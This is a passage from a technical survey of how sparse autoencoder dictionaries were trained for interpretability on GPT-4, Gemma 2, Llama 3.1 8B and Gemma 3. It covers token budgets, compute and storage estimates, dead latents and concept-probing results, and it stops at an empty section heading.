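Each L is the model's prediction loss under one of the three conditions. A score of 100% means the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and 0% means it is no better than replacing the activations with zeros. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%.

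The second measure is the pretraining compute needed to produce a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstructions. This was 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

An example with invented losses shows how both can be true. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when zeros replace the residual stream. A score of 98.2% then corresponds to a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small compared with the increase of 10.0 from using zeros, but language models improve slowly as compute increases, so reducing the loss from 2.18 to 2.0 might take ten times as much compute.

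The zero-ablation score looks good mainly because its baseline is so bad. Setting the residual stream to zero destroys the model's ability to use the text. In the same example, a dictionary that raised the loss to 3.0 would still score 90%, although few people would want to use a model that much worse. The researchers therefore prefer the compute measure, which is more informative for judging whether a dictionary is large enough or has had enough training.

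Converting the loss into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute requires a curve relating the two for the same family of models, which outsiders do not have for GPT-4. The conversion also matches only the average loss, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute could fail on quite different things from GPT-4 running on imperfect reconstructions.

### When recognisable concepts appeared

The researchers also used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether individual latents correspond to concepts, since a low loss doesn't show this. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a review, recognising a language and determining whether a named person was alive. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to one latent at a time and kept the result for the best latent.

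On GPT-4, the scores improved during training, even though the autoencoder was not trained on the task labels. The scores also beat a baseline that used single dimensions of the residual stream. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, latents that did well on the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, or about 600 tokens per latent, a quarter of the way through the run.

This is some of the most direct evidence from the run about how much data a large dictionary needs. If OpenAI had stopped at 10 billion tokens, the dictionary would have had the same nominal size but shown little improvement on this test. But 600 tokens per latent is not a general threshold, since the timing could depend on the learning rate and other settings. Gao and colleagues also call the measure quite noisy, and it relies on the chosen tasks corresponding to features the model uses.

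### Limits of the run

The researchers trained the 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens but ran out of compute before it converged. They therefore left it out of the converged dictionaries they used to estimate how token requirements grow with size. A dictionary of this size needs more than 40 billion tokens to converge, at least with the same method and settings.

Another limit is that each passage had at most 64 tokens, or a few sentences. If every passage supplied all 64, the run used 625 million passages. The researchers acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. They also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the model has more information to represent by then. Training on short passages leaves out the residual stream activations that occur thousands of tokens into a document, and adding more passages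 of the same length would not include them.

Some latents represented fairly abstract things, such as the same concept in several languages, or algebraic rings. However, Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, were not yet clearly about one thing. Random activations are a harder test than the strongest ones, where a latent usually looks most consistent. The researchers thought that better techniques, more latents and more training tokens might solve the problem, but did not test how much each would contribute.

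OpenAI released its GPT-2 dictionaries in full, but for GPT-4 it provided only an online viewer. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, the programmer Willison quotes a notice from the viewer that only 65,536 features are available, about 0.4% of the dictionary. According to the notice, the examples come from the Pile, a public text collection, instead of OpenAI's internal training data, so the viewer does not show the text on which the latents were trained. One latent Willison found seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and passing information to the Admiralty.

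In its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that many latents had no clear pattern and that there was no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. It also suggested that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents, roughly 60 to 60,000 times as many as this dictionary had.

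## Gemma Scope: 4 to 16 billion tokens at every layer of Gemma 2

The Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries described so far each read from a single layer of a proprietary model. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, a collection of smaller dictionaries that covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Anyone can download the models and the dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues published the details in August. They trained the smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the largest on 16 billion and all the others on 8 billion.

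### Widths, sites and tokens

The table gives the reported figures. Layer numbers start from zero.

| Model | Latents | Sites and layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | all three sites, all 26 layers | 4 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | all three sites, all 26 layers | 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768; 131,072; 262,144; 524,288 | residual stream, layer 12 | 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,048,576 | residual stream, layers 5, 12 and 19 | 16 billion |
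| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | all three sites, all 42 layers | 4 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | all three sites, all 42 layers | 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32,768; 65,536; 262,144; 524,288 | residual stream, layer 20 | 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,048,576 | residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16 billion |
| Gemma 2 27B | 131,072 | residual stream, layers 10, 22 and 34 | 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 16,384 | residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 4 billion |
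| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 131,072 | residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 8 billion |

The collection covers every layer of the smaller models at only two widths each. It covers just three of the 27B model's 46 layers, at one width.

The three sites are not quite where their names suggest. For attention, the researchers joined the outputs of all the heads into one vector, before the matrix that mixes them. For the MLP, they took the output after the normalisation step that follows it. For the residual stream, they took the activations after the MLP's output had been added. They also trained one set of transcoders for the MLPs of the 2B model.

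The training text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models, which was mostly English. Among the test collections, the dictionaries did worst on the multilingual Europarl and best on formulaic mathematics problems. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the poor Europarl result comes from the shortage of other languages in the training text. If so, training on more of the same text would be an inefficient way to improve it.

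Gemma Scope trained the dictionaries for the instruction-tuned model on the same documents, wrapped in the markers that surround a user's message and the model's reply. On the instruction-tuned model's own replies, dictionaries trained on the base model increased prediction loss only slightly more than these did. The base-model dictionaries were further behind on reconstruction error.

### Steps and tokens per latent

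Every run used a batch size of 4,096, so the number of steps and the tokens per latent follow by arithmetic.

| Latents | Tokens (reported) | Steps (calculated) | Tokens per latent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 0.98 million | 244,000 |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 1.95 million | 244,000 |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 1.95 million | 122,000 |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 1.95 million | 61,000 |
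| 262,144 | 8 billion | 1.95 million | 30,500 |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 1.95 million | 15,300 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 3.91 million | 15,300 |

Even the widest dictionaries were trained on about six times as many tokens per latent as the GPT-4 dictionary. They have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest ones but used only four times as many tokens. Lieberum and colleagues do not derive the three token budgets from a scaling law.

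### From 400 autoencoders to 2,000

Gemma Scope has autoencoders of two widths at each of 78 sites in the 2B model and 126 in the 9B model, which makes 408. The remaining rows of the first table add 23, for a total of 431 autoencoders with about 34 million latents. This is consistent with the "more than 400" autoencoders and "more than 30 million" features that Lieberum and colleagues report.

These totals count each combination of model, site, layer and width once, but the researchers trained several dictionaries for each, using different values of the sparsity penalty λ. At layer 12 of the 2B model, for example, the five dictionaries with 16,384 latents have L0 values from 22 to 445.

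*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 844 released dictionaries for the residual streams of the 2B and 9B models. The first table lists 150 combinations for those streams, so each has 5.6 versions on average. At that rate, the 431 autoencoders would have about 2,400 versions in total, which agrees with the "over 2,000" that Lieberum and colleagues give.

### Checking the compute formula

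Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process one batch for a dictionary with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds, at 50.8% of the chips' maximum speed. They don't name the site, but the 9B model is the one with this width at every layer, and its residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. The formula from earlier, 12·d·n·T, then gives for one batch

12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 4,096 ≈ 2.31 × 10¹³ operations

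Doing that in 45 milliseconds requires 513 trillion operations per second, or 64 trillion per chip. Google rates the TPUv3 at 123 trillion, so the formula implies that the chips ran at 52% of their maximum, close to the reported figure. The agreement suggests that the code used dense arithmetic, since OpenAI's sparse kernels could in theory have cut the operations to about a sixth.

At this speed, the 1.95 million steps take a little over 24 hours. Covering the 9B model's 126 sites at every sparsity level required roughly 700 such runs, which would have taken one set of eight chips about two years. The researchers used newer chips for some of the runs, especially the widest.

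For dictionaries with 16,384 latents, Gemma Scope put a full copy on each chip and gave each chip part of the batch. Updating a dictionary this small takes less time than loading the data, and splitting the batch meant each chip loaded only its own share. For wider dictionaries, Gemma Scope split the latents across chips instead, because full copies would have had to exchange all their gradients at every step.

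The formula also reproduces the reported compute for the whole project. Training one dictionary for each combination in the first table takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, and training 5.6 versions of each brings the total to about 6.6 × 10²². This assumes that the other sites have as many versions as the residual stream and activations of similar length. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six, that took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. By this estimate, Gemma Scope used about 21% as much compute as GPT-3, and Lieberum and colleagues report "over 20%". In the announcement, they also put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

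### Storing the activations

The researchers ran the language models first and saved the activations to disk, using four bytes for each number. For one residual-stream site in the 9B model, 8 billion tokens take up

8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 104 TiB

which matches the reported figure of about 100 TiB. (A TiB, or tebibyte, is about 1.1 trillion bytes, and 1,024 of them make a pebibyte, or PiB.) The 2B model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so each site there needs about 67 TiB. If the attention and MLP sites are about as large, all 204 sites in the two models need about 18 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues give 17 PiB for this part and about 20 PiB for everything they saved. The additional data includes the longer runs, the 27B model and a generous reserve of extra tokens. The longer runs account for little of it: another 8 billion tokens at six residual-stream sites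 would add only 0.5 PiB.

Storing numbers in two bytes would have halved these totals. The researchers found that running the finished dictionaries and the language model at this lower precision made a negligible difference, but they trained everything at the higher precision.

The Gemma Scope researchers stored activations mainly because it was cheaper than recomputing them. They estimated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating it once. By a rough count, running a 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, while training one dictionary of 131,072 latents on the result takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹, about a third as many. One pass through the model supplies activations for every dictionary, but without storage, the researchers would have had to repeat much of that pass each time they retrained one.

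Stored data also let them try new sparsity settings without fixing everything else in advance, and retrain whenever they liked. Lieberum and colleagues name three situations that would favour generating activations during training, as the Llama Scope project later did:

- there is a hard limit on disk space
- the disks cannot deliver data fast enough
- the exact combinations of settings are known beforehand

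The second condition is hard to meet. A batch of 4,096 activations from the 9B model's residual stream is about 59 million bytes, so a single run that processes one batch every 45 milliseconds reads 1.2 GiB per second. Lieberum and colleagues put the requirement at more than 1 GiB per second. Runs with narrower dictionaries finish each batch sooner, so they need data even faster.

The researchers set up shared servers for each site so that each run didn't have to read the same files separately. Each server read its own slice of the data and kept batches in memory, continually replacing old ones with new ones. All the runs at that site, whatever their width or sparsity level, requested batches from it. If a slow or interrupted run missed some, the server could go through the data again to supply them.

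This made training much more efficient, but runs at the same site did not necessarily train on the same data, or in the same order. The researchers also shuffled activations only within groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not check this systematically.

### What extra latents bought in reconstruction

To study the effect of width, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, on the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. They used the same set of sparsity penalties for each width. The dictionaries with about a million latents were trained with different penalties, so they are not part of this experiment.

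At a given L0, wider dictionaries harmed the model's predictions less when their reconstructions replaced its activations. Most of their latents were also active less often. With an L0 of 50, the average latent is active once in 328 tokens in the narrowest dictionary and once in about 10,500 in the widest. Over the whole training run, that is 12 million activations per latent in the narrowest dictionary and 760,000 in the widest.

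Zaher and colleagues later measured reconstruction error on web text for all 844 residual-stream dictionaries. At each layer, they described error by a power law, proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of latents. At an L0 of 50, α ranged from 0.23 down to 0.12 across layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model. Doubling the number of latents therefore reduced error by 15% at the best of these layers and 8% at the worst. If these rates held over the full range, going from 16,384 to about a million latents would reduce error by 62% and 39% respectively, for 256 times as much training compute. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the dictionaries with 131,072 latents had higher error than those with 16,384.

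The gains from width also shrank as the dictionaries grew. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that, for layer 20 of the 9B model with L0 near 60, the unexplained variance fell towards a constant above zero. The paper split the error into a part that can be predicted linearly from the original activation and a remainder. The remainder stayed roughly the same at every width, so all the improvement came from the predictable part. The tokens with high error were also mostly the same in wider and narrower dictionaries.

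It is hard to tell how much of this slowdown comes from the activations and how much from the token budgets. Zaher and colleagues discarded some measurements that did not fit their scaling law, mostly from the two largest widths, which had the fewest tokens per latent. They therefore describe their results as a property of the released dictionaries, not of fully trained ones.

Allowing more active latents also reduces the error, and with dense arithmetic it requires no extra training compute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for dictionaries of 16,384 latents at layer 12 of the 2B model, the unexplained variance was 24.5% with an L0 of 42 and 20.6% with an L0 of 82, a relative reduction of 16%. This is slightly larger than the reduction from doubling the width at the best of the three layers, although the two papers measure error differently. The disadvantage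 is that each activation is then split among about twice as many latents.

### New latents, duplicates and unused latents

Like the larger Sonnet dictionaries, the wider Gemma Scope dictionaries contain both new latents and variants of existing ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested this at layer 12 of the 2B model by adding latents from the dictionary of 32,768 to the one of 16,384. Added latents with a cosine similarity below 0.4 to every existing latent tended to reduce the error. Those closer to an existing latent tended to increase it, because the dictionary then counted the same content twice, so they were useful only as replacements for the latents they resembled.

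A larger dictionary may also leave a larger share of its latents unused on a given text. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that, on Wikipedia articles, about 96% of latents were in use in the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 2B model, compared with 76% in the larger ones. For the 9B model, the figures were 90% and 58%. Some of the unused latents may respond to code or other material that is rare on Wikipedia, so they are not necessarily dead.

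### What extra latents bought in tests of single concepts

Dictionaries with better reconstruction did not score better on several tests of whether latents match concepts. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* gives scores for every released width at layer 12 of the 2B model. The probing test picks the latent that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples, averaged over 113 tasks. The disentanglement test changes latents to alter one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, and checks whether its other attributes stay the same. The table shows the version of each dictionary with an L0 closest to 70, though the narrowest has an L0 of 82.

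| Latents | L0 | Probing accuracy | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 82 | 76.3% | 0.696 |
| 32,768 | 76 | 76.1% | 0.708 |
| 65,536 | 72 | 76.5% | 0.704 |
| 131,072 | 67 | 75.5% | 0.708 |
| 262,144 | 67 | 75.1% | 0.704 |
| 524,288 | 65 | 75.2% | 0.696 |
| 1,048,576 | 73 | 75.3% | 0.693 |

Width made almost no difference to probing accuracy or disentanglement. The number of active latents (L0) mattered much more. In the narrowest dictionary, raising L0 from 22 to 445 increased probing accuracy from 73% to 77% and disentanglement from 0.60 to 0.75. Width may help slightly at higher L0. The widest dictionary reached 77.9% probing accuracy with 207 active latents, compared with 76.8% for the narrowest with 176.

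*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly found that narrower dictionaries were very slightly better for probing at layer 20 of the 9B model. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, wider Gemma Scope dictionaries preserved more of the model's predictive ability, and their latents were easier for a language model to explain. But they did worse on two tests of removing a concept by switching off a few latents, and on feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead.

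These tests cannot justify the size of the token budgets either. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also trained dictionaries at layer 12, on only 50 million tokens, using BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits active latents per batch instead of per token. At their best sparsity levels, these dictionaries scored 76.7% in probing with 16,384 latents and 77.3% with 524,288. The best Gemma Scope scores at the same widths were 77.3% and 77.4%, after training on 80 and 160 times as many tokens. The comparison is imperfect because the BatchTopK runs used activations rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, and the larger BatchTopK dictionary had 800 active latents, while its Gemma Scope counterpart had 227.

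The paper's own method, BeFOND, needed even less data. It finds each token's active latents by repeated refinement instead of using an encoder. With 524,288 latents, it matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens, although each token took 12 to 14 times as long to process as with BatchTopK.

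## Llama Scope: 256 dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, two months after the Gemma Scope paper, a group led by Fudan University in Shanghai released 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, described in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). They trained the dictionaries on SlimPajama, a public English collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources, whereas the Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 dictionaries were all trained on proprietary text. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens, but do not report how many tokens they used in total.

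### Positions and widths

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the group trained dictionaries at four positions in each:

- the residual stream after the MLP
- the attention output
- the MLP output
- a transcoder, which reads the MLP's input and predicts its output

Llama Scope includes one dictionary with 32,768 latents and one with 131,072 at each of four positions in every layer. Activations have 4,096 dimensions at all four positions, so the expansion factors are 8 and 32. The suite has about 21 million latents in total. Of the 256 dictionaries, 64 are transcoders and the other 192 are autoencoders.

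Unlike Gemma Scope, the group read the attention output after the matrix that mixes the heads.

### Starting with 4,096 active latents

All the dictionaries use TopK with k = 50, but He and colleagues ranked latents by activation value times the length of their decoder vectors, the same product that Anthropic penalised in its Sonnet dictionaries. After training, they replaced TopK with a JumpReLU threshold.

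Llama Scope also reduced k, the number of active latents per token, gradually from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training. In the narrow dictionary, the average latent is active once in 8 tokens at the start and once in 655 after the reduction. In the wide dictionary, it goes from once in 32 to once in 2,621. Every latent therefore has a good chance of receiving a gradient early on, before k reaches 50.

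As a result, 50·T/n understates how often the average latent is active during training. If k fell linearly, the first tenth of the run would contain about 80% of all activations. Most of these would occur before the dictionary became sparse, so they are probably less useful for learning a specific direction.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan team responsible for Llama Scope, did not use the auxiliary loss that OpenAI used to revive dead latents in its GPT-4 dictionary, and reported that dead latents were rarely a problem. But the *Llama Scope* model card marks the wide dictionaries for attention outputs as "not recommended" because so many of their latents are inactive.

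### Why attention dictionaries have so many dead latents

Members of the same team later found a likely explanation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions the activations really use. Their measure, effective rank, comes from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, ..., which describe how far the activations spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

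effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank of the activations ranges from 1, if they all lie along one line, to 4,096, if they spread equally in all 4,096 directions. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 2,500 for the attention output and 3,600 for the residual stream.

A latent that starts with a random direction points partly into dimensions that the attention output hardly uses, so it is less likely to rank among the top k. In Llama Scope, the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two had lower effective rank and more dead latents than the other sites. This is a correlation, and Wang and colleagues do not establish the causal mechanism.

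They also trained dictionaries on attention outputs at layer 15, with 32,768 latents and k = 50. About 16,100 latents (49%) died with plain TopK, compared with about 55 with OpenAI's auxiliary loss. When they instead confined the starting directions to the 768 dimensions in which the activations vary most, about 4 died. Their listed settings do not include the gradual reduction of k, so the 49% may be higher than the rate in Llama Scope.

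Nearly doubling the number of living latents reduced reconstruction error by only 3% to 5%. Normalized error fell from 0.334 with plain TopK to 0.322 with the auxiliary loss and 0.317 with the new starting directions.

Residual-stream dictionaries can have dead latents too, and the rate varies so much with layer and k that a single figure for a whole suite would hide most of the variation. In the same group's runs at layer 15, 8% of 32,768 latents died with k = 64 and 46% died with k = 32. At layer 23, fewer than 1% died at either value of k.

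### The missing token total

Neither the paper nor the model card gives a token budget. The closest figures are in a script for replicating Llama Scope in *Language Model SAEs*, OpenMOSS's code repository. The script sets the number of training tokens for the two released widths and for an unreleased third width with an expansion factor of 128. The batch size is 2,048, and the other columns are calculated from it.

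| Latents | Tokens (replication script) | Steps (calculated) | Tokens per latent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.8 billion | 391,000 | 24,400 |
| 131,072 | 1.6 billion | 781,000 | 12,200 |
| 524,288 (not released) | 3.2 billion | 1,563,000 | 6,100 |

Each row has four times as many latents as the one above it but only twice as many tokens, so the token budget grows with the square root of the dictionary size. Gemma Scope used 8 billion tokens for each of the same two widths, ten times as many for the smaller and five times as many for the larger.

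The script shows how to train dictionaries but does not record the released runs, and the repository's examples are outdated, according to its introduction. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than the totals that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published.

Later work by the team makes 0.8 billion plausible for the narrow dictionaries. Wang and colleagues used 800 million SlimPajama tokens for each of their dictionaries, with the same 1,024-token limit. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes training sparse replacements for Llama's attention layers on 800 million tokens, which it calls adequate for convergence. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists a mix of 400 million SlimPajama tokens and 400 million tokens from mathematical reasoning for *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, which belongs to a later suite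 for a reasoning model built on Llama.

The evidence for 1.6 billion is weaker. Wang and colleagues kept their budget at 800 million tokens even for dictionaries with about a million latents, or 763 tokens per latent, so they evidently did not always give wider dictionaries more data.

The Llama Scope paper estimates that saving activations in advance would take about 2 TB. Each activation takes 8 KB (4,096 numbers of two bytes each), so 2 TB would hold about 240 million tokens. The script's token budgets would require 6.6 TB for the narrow dictionary and 13 TB for the wide one. The estimate is therefore inconsistent with the script, unless it covers only part of the data.

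*Example setups of Llamascopium*, the team's later guide to its renamed code library, says that 800 million activations from one layer of the small model Pythia-160M need about 6 TB. They would need at most 2.5 TB, even at four bytes per number. The same number of Llama activations would need 6.6 TB at two bytes per number, so the figure may come from a Llama run, but the guide doesn't say so.

A separate experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, suggests how well dictionaries trained on budgets like these would perform. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token. The table gives the best share of variance explained at each budget.

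| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 32,000 | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| about 128,000 | 67.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

The narrow dictionary had almost stopped improving by 640 million tokens, while the wide one was still improving. If Llama Scope behaved similarly, 800 million tokens would have been nearly enough for its narrow dictionaries at this site, but its wide ones would have benefited from more.

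### Generating activations during training

Lieberum and colleagues saved Gemma 2's activations to disk before training. The Llama Scope researchers generated them as they went:

1. Each graphics processor holds its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B and runs it on different documents.
2. The activations from the chosen position go into a buffer in memory, which the code shuffles.
3. The autoencoder trains on batches from the buffer until it has used half of the contents.
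4. The language models run on new documents to refill the buffer, and the code shuffles it again.

Shuffling matters because tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations. A batch of 2,048 activations taken in order would contain two full-length documents. The buffer in the replication script holds 500,000 activations, enough for about 490 such documents, and takes up only 4.1 GB. Half of it supplies about 122 batches, so the run for a narrow dictionary would refill the buffer about 3,200 times.

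Processors generate activations from separate text without communicating. To train a large dictionary, they can split its latents between them, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The replication script splits latents only for the unreleased width, which it trains on two processors. A dictionary with 131,072 latents has about 1.1 billion parameters, far fewer than the language model.

This method needs almost no disk space. Saving 1.6 billion activations for each of the 128 positions would have taken about 1.7 PB, beyond the means of most university groups. However, it requires repeated passes through the language model, which Gemma Scope avoided by storing activations. If the dictionaries of two widths at one position are trained in separate runs on the script's budgets, the model processes 2.4 billion tokens, although 1.6 billion saved activations would be enough for both.

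Running the whole model on 800 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, assuming two operations per parameter per token. Training a narrow dictionary on the resulting activations takes 1.3 × 10¹⁸, a tenth as many. For a wide dictionary trained on 1.6 billion tokens, running the model takes 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and training the dictionary takes 1.0 × 10¹⁹. Running the model only up to the layer whose activations are needed saves about half of the model's operations on average.

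If each dictionary had its own pass over the data and used the script's token budget, the whole suite would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations to generate activations and 1.5 × 10²¹ to train the dictionaries. A single pass over 1.6 billion tokens would have generated activations for all 128 positions with about 1% of the operations needed to generate them separately.

The team's later guide describes saved activations as the more common choice in practice.

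### Reusing a smaller set of activations

Koriagin and colleagues tested a compromise in which they saved a limited number of activations and trained on them repeatedly. They held the total budget fixed and varied how many of the activations were distinct, from all of them down to 1 in 128. With a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, 40 million distinct activations were enough to bring a dictionary of about 32,000 latents within half a percentage point of the best run's explained variance. A dictionary of about 128,000 latents needed 160 million.

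At 8 KB per activation, these sets take up 0.33 TB and 1.3 TB. So the 2 TB that He and colleagues wanted to avoid would have held enough activations for either width, at least at this layer and with this tolerance. The number of activations needed also depends on the text. Dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained on 640 million tokens needed 40 million distinct activations for Python code and 80 million for mathematical text.

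To describe the declining value of repeats, Koriagin and colleagues convert a repeated set into an equivalent number of fresh activations:

N_eff = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of distinct activations, and R = T/U − 1 is the number of times training repeats them after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is much smaller than R*, repeats are almost as good as new data, and N_eff is close to T. When R is much larger than R*, N_eff approaches U·(1 + R*), and further passes add almost nothing.

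In the fitted law, R* is proportional to n^(−0.526), so making the dictionary four times as wide cuts R* by about half. A wider dictionary therefore needs more distinct activations as well as more training. Repeating saved activations cannot help the dictionary learn a concept that is absent from them.

### What the wider dictionaries added

Llama Scope found that its wide dictionaries offered a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than its narrow ones. If the training runs followed the replication script, the wide dictionaries trained on twice as many tokens, so width may not explain the whole difference. Koriagin and colleagues avoided this problem by training both widths on the same number of tokens. At 1.28 billion tokens, their wider dictionary left 28.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 31.9% for the narrower one. At 128 million tokens, the gap was only 1.2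 percentage points, so most of the benefit of width appeared only with longer training.

The wide dictionaries also contained concepts that the narrow ones lacked. The Llama Scope paper gives the example of a Brexit latent found only in the wide dictionary. If the frequency rule from the Sonnet dictionaries held for Llama and no latents were dead, the threshold would fall from one mention in 33,000 tokens to one in 131,000. Brexit's frequency could plausibly lie between the two, but one example is not enough to test the rule.

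### Longer texts and the instruction-tuned model

Because the researchers cut documents at 1,024 tokens, the dictionaries never trained on activations from later positions. Reconstruction error was about 12% higher on longer texts. Some of this increase may be unrelated to the training data, since Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct. Training a dictionary on long documents would show how much of the increase could be removed by changing the data.

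The Fudan team trained the dictionaries only on the base model, but they also worked well on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Lieberum and colleagues had found much the same for Gemma 2 9B when they measured the effect on the model's predictions. One set of dictionaries may therefore be enough for many purposes when models differ only in this kind of finetuning. For the later reasoning model, however, the Fudan team did new training rather than rely on transfer, and drew half of the new tokens from mathematical reasoning.

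## Gemma Scope 2: dictionaries on five sizes of Gemma 3

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released dictionaries for Gemma 3, a family of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite's training but, like the Llama Scope paper, does not give a token budget. Google DeepMind published the amount of data it stored, which suggests a budget of roughly 10 billion tokens.

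### What the suite covers

The autoencoders use the same three sites as the first suite: attention output, MLP output and residual stream. The table shows the widths and target L0 values for each type of dictionary. Here 16k means 16,384 latents, 256k means 262,144 and 1M means 1,048,576.

| Type | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, three sites | every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
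| Autoencoders, three sites | four layers | 16k, 64k, 256k; also 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders | every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | four layers | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | four layers together | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1M | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B models only) | all layers together | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

The four layers are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Every dictionary has one version for the base model and another for the instruction-tuned model.

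The biggest change is for the 27B model. For Gemma 2 27B, Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders only on the residual stream at 3 of 46 layers, with 131,072 latents each. The new suite covers all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Counting each combination of site, layer and width once, it has 388 autoencoders with about 57 million latents in total, up from 3 with 0.39 million. Researchers tracing a computation through the 27B model no longer have to guess what happens in the 11 layers between one dictionary and the next.

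Some of the new dictionaries are very sparse. In a dictionary with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 10, the average latent is active once in about 26,000 tokens, compared with once in 164 tokens for a dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100. The larger dictionary therefore needs 160 times as many tokens to give its average latent the same number of examples.

McDougall and colleagues reached these L0 values by penalising the squared difference between L0 and a target. In the first suite, the researchers set the penalty weight λ and accepted whatever L0 resulted. A second penalty applies to latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

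The single direction with the most variance is easy to reconstruct, so the usual reconstruction score for Gemma Scope 2 overstates how well the rest of the activation is reconstructed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the share of variance left unexplained is about 2.1 times higher when that direction is excluded. By the paper's approximate formula, the direction accounts for about half of the variance.

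### No published token budget

The Gemma Scope 2 paper gives no token total in its text or appendices, and its table of dictionaries lacks the tokens column that the first paper's table had. McDougall and colleagues write that they largely kept the earlier method and discuss a setting in detail only where it differs. Taken literally, this would mean that the earlier schedule of 4, 8 and 16 billion tokens still applied. But the omission is weak evidence of that, because the paper also restates several unchanged settings, including the learning rate and the batch size of 4,096.

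The full runs must have used more than 205 million tokens, because the sparsity penalty increases over the first 50,000 steps, which use that many.

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card lists widths and layers but no token count. For the exact L0, it refers users to a configuration file saved with each dictionary. If those files also record the number of training steps, they would be better evidence than any estimate from storage. Neuronpedia's page for one of the 27B transcoders shows "No Configuration Found". The page also lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, about 122 million tokens in total, which were used for its example activations, not for training.

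### An estimate from 110 petabytes

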